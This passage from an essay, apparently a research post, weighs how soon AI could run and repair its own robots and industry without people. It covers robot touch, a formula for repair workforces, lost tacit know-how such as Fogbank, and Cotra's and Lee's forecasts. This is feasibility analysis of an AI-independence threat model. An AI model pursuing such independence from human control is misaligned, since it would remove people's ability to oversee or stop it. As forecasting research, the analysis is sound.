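Progress may depend more on data than on computing power. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites an Epoch AI finding that training the largest models for handling objects took about 1% as much computing power as training leading models in other fields. Data may soon be less scarce. A training center in the Chinese city of Cixi expects its 40 robots to provide about 90 hours of practice a day. Wallstreetcn reports that Figure collects 35 minutes of human behavior every second, or about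 50,000 hours a day. Recordings of people are less directly useful than robot practice, but Figure's test suggests that they help a lot.

### Hands and touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that most companies are collecting the wrong data. He writes that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had spent decades finding ways to record each of them and play it back to people. Those methods kept the information that mattered. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, so videos of human hands leave out much of what the hands are doing.

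Brooks notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. He also argues that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, so most robots still use two-fingered grippers or suction cups. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace human manual workers at lower cost within decades.

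Robots have since done more without a sense of touch than Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson expected. Holson had proposed 15 household challenges, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, and thought the hardest might take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, using only cameras. A camera near the gripper can show how far its rubber fingers bend, and the software can use this to estimate force. However, Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on these tasks at only about 52%.

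Other companies are adding touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot with pressure sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. The robot has unscrewed bottle caps, picked out single pills and measured doses with a syringe, according to VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. Collier suggested in the conversation between Cotra and Lee that robots might not need human-like touch if other sensors could make up for its absence, as lidar and radar make up for the limits of cameras in self-driving cars.

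Brooks's match experiment also supports a more optimistic conclusion than his. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match in about 28 seconds. She could feel forces elsewhere in her hand and had a lifetime of practice, so a robot might not do as well. But if poor touch only made robots four times slower, an AI could compensate by using more of them.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. One way to test this is to have a person control the robot remotely. If the person can do the job, the body is good enough and the software is the problem. Physical Intelligence trained its robots on hundreds of such demonstrations, so their simple grippers could evidently use a key. Cotra seems largely right about dexterity, at least for ordinary household tasks.

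General-purpose AI models are also getting better at supervising the specialized software that moves robot arms. The AI company Anthropic found that the combination usually did worse than the specialized software alone, but that the best models closed most of the gap and helped with tasks the software couldn't do by itself. Better AI would not stop a robot's fingers from wearing out, though, and Brooks's point about durability has had fewer answers.

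### How many robots it takes to repair robots

Lee told Cotra that a robot would be useless to most businesses if its elbow motor wore out after a week and the robot had to go back to the factory. If an AI had no people to repair its robots, other robots would have to do it, and those robots would break down too.

Let m be the number of hours a robot works between failures, and h the hours of robot labor that each repair takes. For every hour that a robot works, the workforce then owes h/m hours of repair. To keep U robots free for other work, it needs

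N = U / (1 − h/m)

working robots in total. This has the same form as the formula for a factory's parts list, because repair robots need repair robots of their own. If h is equal to or greater than m, the system can't keep up at any size, because a robot breaks down before it has finished fixing another one.

Public data on m are poor. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports "minimal hardware failures" in more than 1,250 hours, which is about nine weeks' work for a robot that runs 80% of the time. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* says the target was zero human interventions, but according to Assembly Magazine, Figure did not share how well the robots met its goals. If there were three failures, m would be about 400 hours. Figure hasn't said how long the repairs took either, so the table below tries three values.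 It also assumes that robots work at a quarter of human speed.

| Time between failures | Repair takes a person 2 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 hours | 0.6 | 3 | 15 |
| 400 hours | 2 | 11 | 67 |
| 134 hours (about a week) | 6 | 43 | can't keep up |
| 50 hours | 19 | 400 | can't keep up |

*Repair robots needed for every 100 robots doing other work*

Most of these burdens are manageable. Even Lee's robot that fails every week would be good enough if a person could fix it in two hours. But the number of repair robots rises steeply near the limit. With 50 hours between failures, raising the repair time from 10 human hours to 11¼ would increase the number of repair robots from 400 to 900. The table also leaves out robots waiting for repair. If one robot repairs each broken one and there is never a queue, as many robots are being repaired as are doing repairs.

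Designers could shorten repairs by making each forearm a single unit that another robot can swap in minutes. Someone would still have to fix or replace the faulty forearm, but that work could move to a workshop designed for robots. Designers could also make failures less common. The forearm failed most often at BMW, mainly because of heat, and heise online reports that Figure solved part of the problem by removing a circuit board. Human engineers diagnosed that fault and redesigned the arm, which is harder than changing a part. Rivière and Denain mention software that adapts when a robot loses a limb or one of its motors jams, so some damaged robots might keep working until help arrived.

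The formula assumes that robots can fix every failure. If they can't fix one failure in 50, a robot that fails every week lasts about a year on average. A workforce that would otherwise double every year shrinks if its robots last less than about 17 months on average. To reach 17 months, robots that fail every week would have to repair about 74 of every 75 failures. With 400 hours between failures, they would have to repair only 24 of every 25.

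An AI could also replace broken robots instead of repairing them, as Lee suggested. Freitas and Merkle quote a similar idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined asteroid factories that recycled broken machines and grew as long as they made new ones faster than the old ones broke. But a robot takes much more work to build than to repair. At the American labor rates used earlier for industrial machinery, robots working at quarter speed would need about 3,500 hours to do the physical work of building a $100,000 robot and its parts. A workforce that scrapped its robots at the first failure would therefore need them to run for six months just to build their own replacements. At $13,500, the price Rivière and Denain give for Unitree's G1, a robot would take about 470 hours to build and would need to run for three and a half weeks. If robots failed every week, neither kind could be replaced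 fast enough.

Besides repairing robots, the same workforce would have to maintain turbines, pumps, furnaces and chip-making machines, which vary much more than a fleet of identical robots.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Even a robot with perfect hands would need to know what to do. Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, which is know-how that hasn't been written down. For example, they know which settings prevent a problem on one particular machine.

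Workers in other industries have this kind of knowledge too. Tide News gives the example of experienced chemical plant workers who can tell from a machine's noise or vibration what is happening inside it. A microphone can easily record the sound, but learning which sounds come before which faults is difficult, and serious faults may be too rare to provide many examples.

The United States lost know-how of this kind with Fogbank, a classified material used in some nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible no longer knew how to make it, because it had kept few records from the 1980s and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. When engineers rebuilt the process, the product did not match the original at first. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient,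 which modern purification removed. The original workers apparently hadn't known that the impurity mattered.

One of Cotra's two replies to Lee is that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs would be profitable. Lee was unsure it would be, because he expects that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines. Replacing those people might save some wages without producing many more chips. Cotra and Collier answered that demand for AI chips exceeds TSMC's capacity, and that a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build plants elsewhere. This seems a strong reason to expect companies to train AI on chip-making, though not on everything upstream of it.

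Training an AI on workers' behavior would also miss some important details. An AI that had watched the original Fogbank workers might have copied every step and still not known about the impurity. It would have succeeded only while its suppliers kept sending the same impure ingredient. An AI rebuilding industry with new mines and simpler plants would change many of its ingredients at once.

Cotra also replies that AI may become intelligent enough to work such things out. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Fogbank supports this, since engineers did recover the process by experiment. However, they had only one material to recover and a working economy to supply them.

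The evidence on current AI is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark, published in July, that tests whether AI systems get better at a complex board game by playing it, and concludes that they seem to struggle to learn from experience. Newer models may do better, and results from a board game may not carry over to running a chemical plant. But Cotra's reply depends on AI being able to learn from experience. AI systems know far more of what is in textbooks than any engineer does, which helps them choose sensible experiments, but they would still have to learn what the textbooks left out.

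Experiments also take time. If a batch of chips takes three months to make and the AI needs 40 rounds of changes, one after another, restarting the plant takes ten years. The AI could shorten this by testing steps separately or trying many settings at once.

The number of processes makes the problem worse. If an AI has a 99% chance of mastering each of the 109 stages in Globaia's atlas before its inherited chips run out, and the chances are independent, it has only a 33% chance (0.99¹⁰⁹) of mastering them all. At 99.9% per stage, the chance is 90%. An AI would do better if it could find a substitute for a stage it had failed to master, or if it had run the whole chain while people were still there to correct it.

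That last possibility is probably the most important. In Lee's example, the workers are gone before anyone has learned from them, whereas Cotra expects AI to take over their jobs gradually, while they can still help. If she is right, little unwritten knowledge may be lost when the people are gone. Lee allows that some AI might by then have all the information the others need.

### Ten years or fifty

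Lee's median forecast is that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away, compared with ten or less for Cotra. Lee gives it a less than 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

Lee bases his forecast partly on robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he saw Starship's sidewalk robots delivering lunches at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough, and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects the robots needed too much repair and human help to be very profitable. Self-driving cars also spread slowly. Holson notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

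These examples are good evidence about ordinary businesses in the past, but weaker evidence about the world Cotra expects, in which AI does most of the engineering. Her forecast relies on companies automating physical and mental work at the same time and on AI becoming much more intelligent overall.

The one longer estimate comes from *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), which suggests that full independence could take more than a century at current technology levels. The paper lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, including self-repair and the supply of spare parts. The estimate deserves little weight because the difficulty ratings came from asking language models of the time for their opinions.

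Production figures alone don't settle the disagreement. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts that humanoid shipments will pass 510,000 a year by 2030. If shipments grow to that level at a constant annual rate from the 50,000 that Counterpoint projects for 2026, companies will have shipped about 1.1 million humanoids by the end of 2030. At the same rate, the total would pass 100 million in 2038. Counting from 2026, that is within the 10 to 20 years Lee allows for this expansion, but he would start counting only when a robot could do what a human body can. When Cotra asked him whether such a trend could be extrapolated once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough, Lee agreed that growth in manufacturing is fairly predictable once it starts, but said that repairability is not.

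Both named things they would watch over the next two or three years.

| Observation | Who would watch it | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoid robots | both | shipments almost quadrupled in a year, mostly for shows, research and data |
| Quality of robot hands | Cotra | some now have touch sensors, no standard measure of progress |
| General-purpose robot software | Cotra | 56% success at three trained tasks in unfamiliar homes |
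| Cost and repairability | Lee | prices from $13,500, no useful repair data |
| Humanoids that can replace workers directly | Lee | trials at single workstations |
| Automation of chip-making and power production | Cotra | no complete map of who does what |

Cotra said she would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated, which it hasn't. She would also want to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or only cost. Her other route to self-sufficiency, through microscopic machines, would not depend on general-purpose robotics or robot hands.

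Lee said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing." By that test, the past year's developments should move him somewhat closer to Cotra's view. But if robotics advanced quickly with few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people would remain essential, because he expects companies to prefer specialized machines with a person beside them. Some manufacturers are taking that approach. Carscoops reports that General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, and quotes an MIT researcher who says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem."

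The rise in shipments would be stronger evidence if most of the robots were doing factory work. A more useful test for the minimum base would be to leave robots in a working plant for a year, with spare parts but no people, and count the faults they could not fix.
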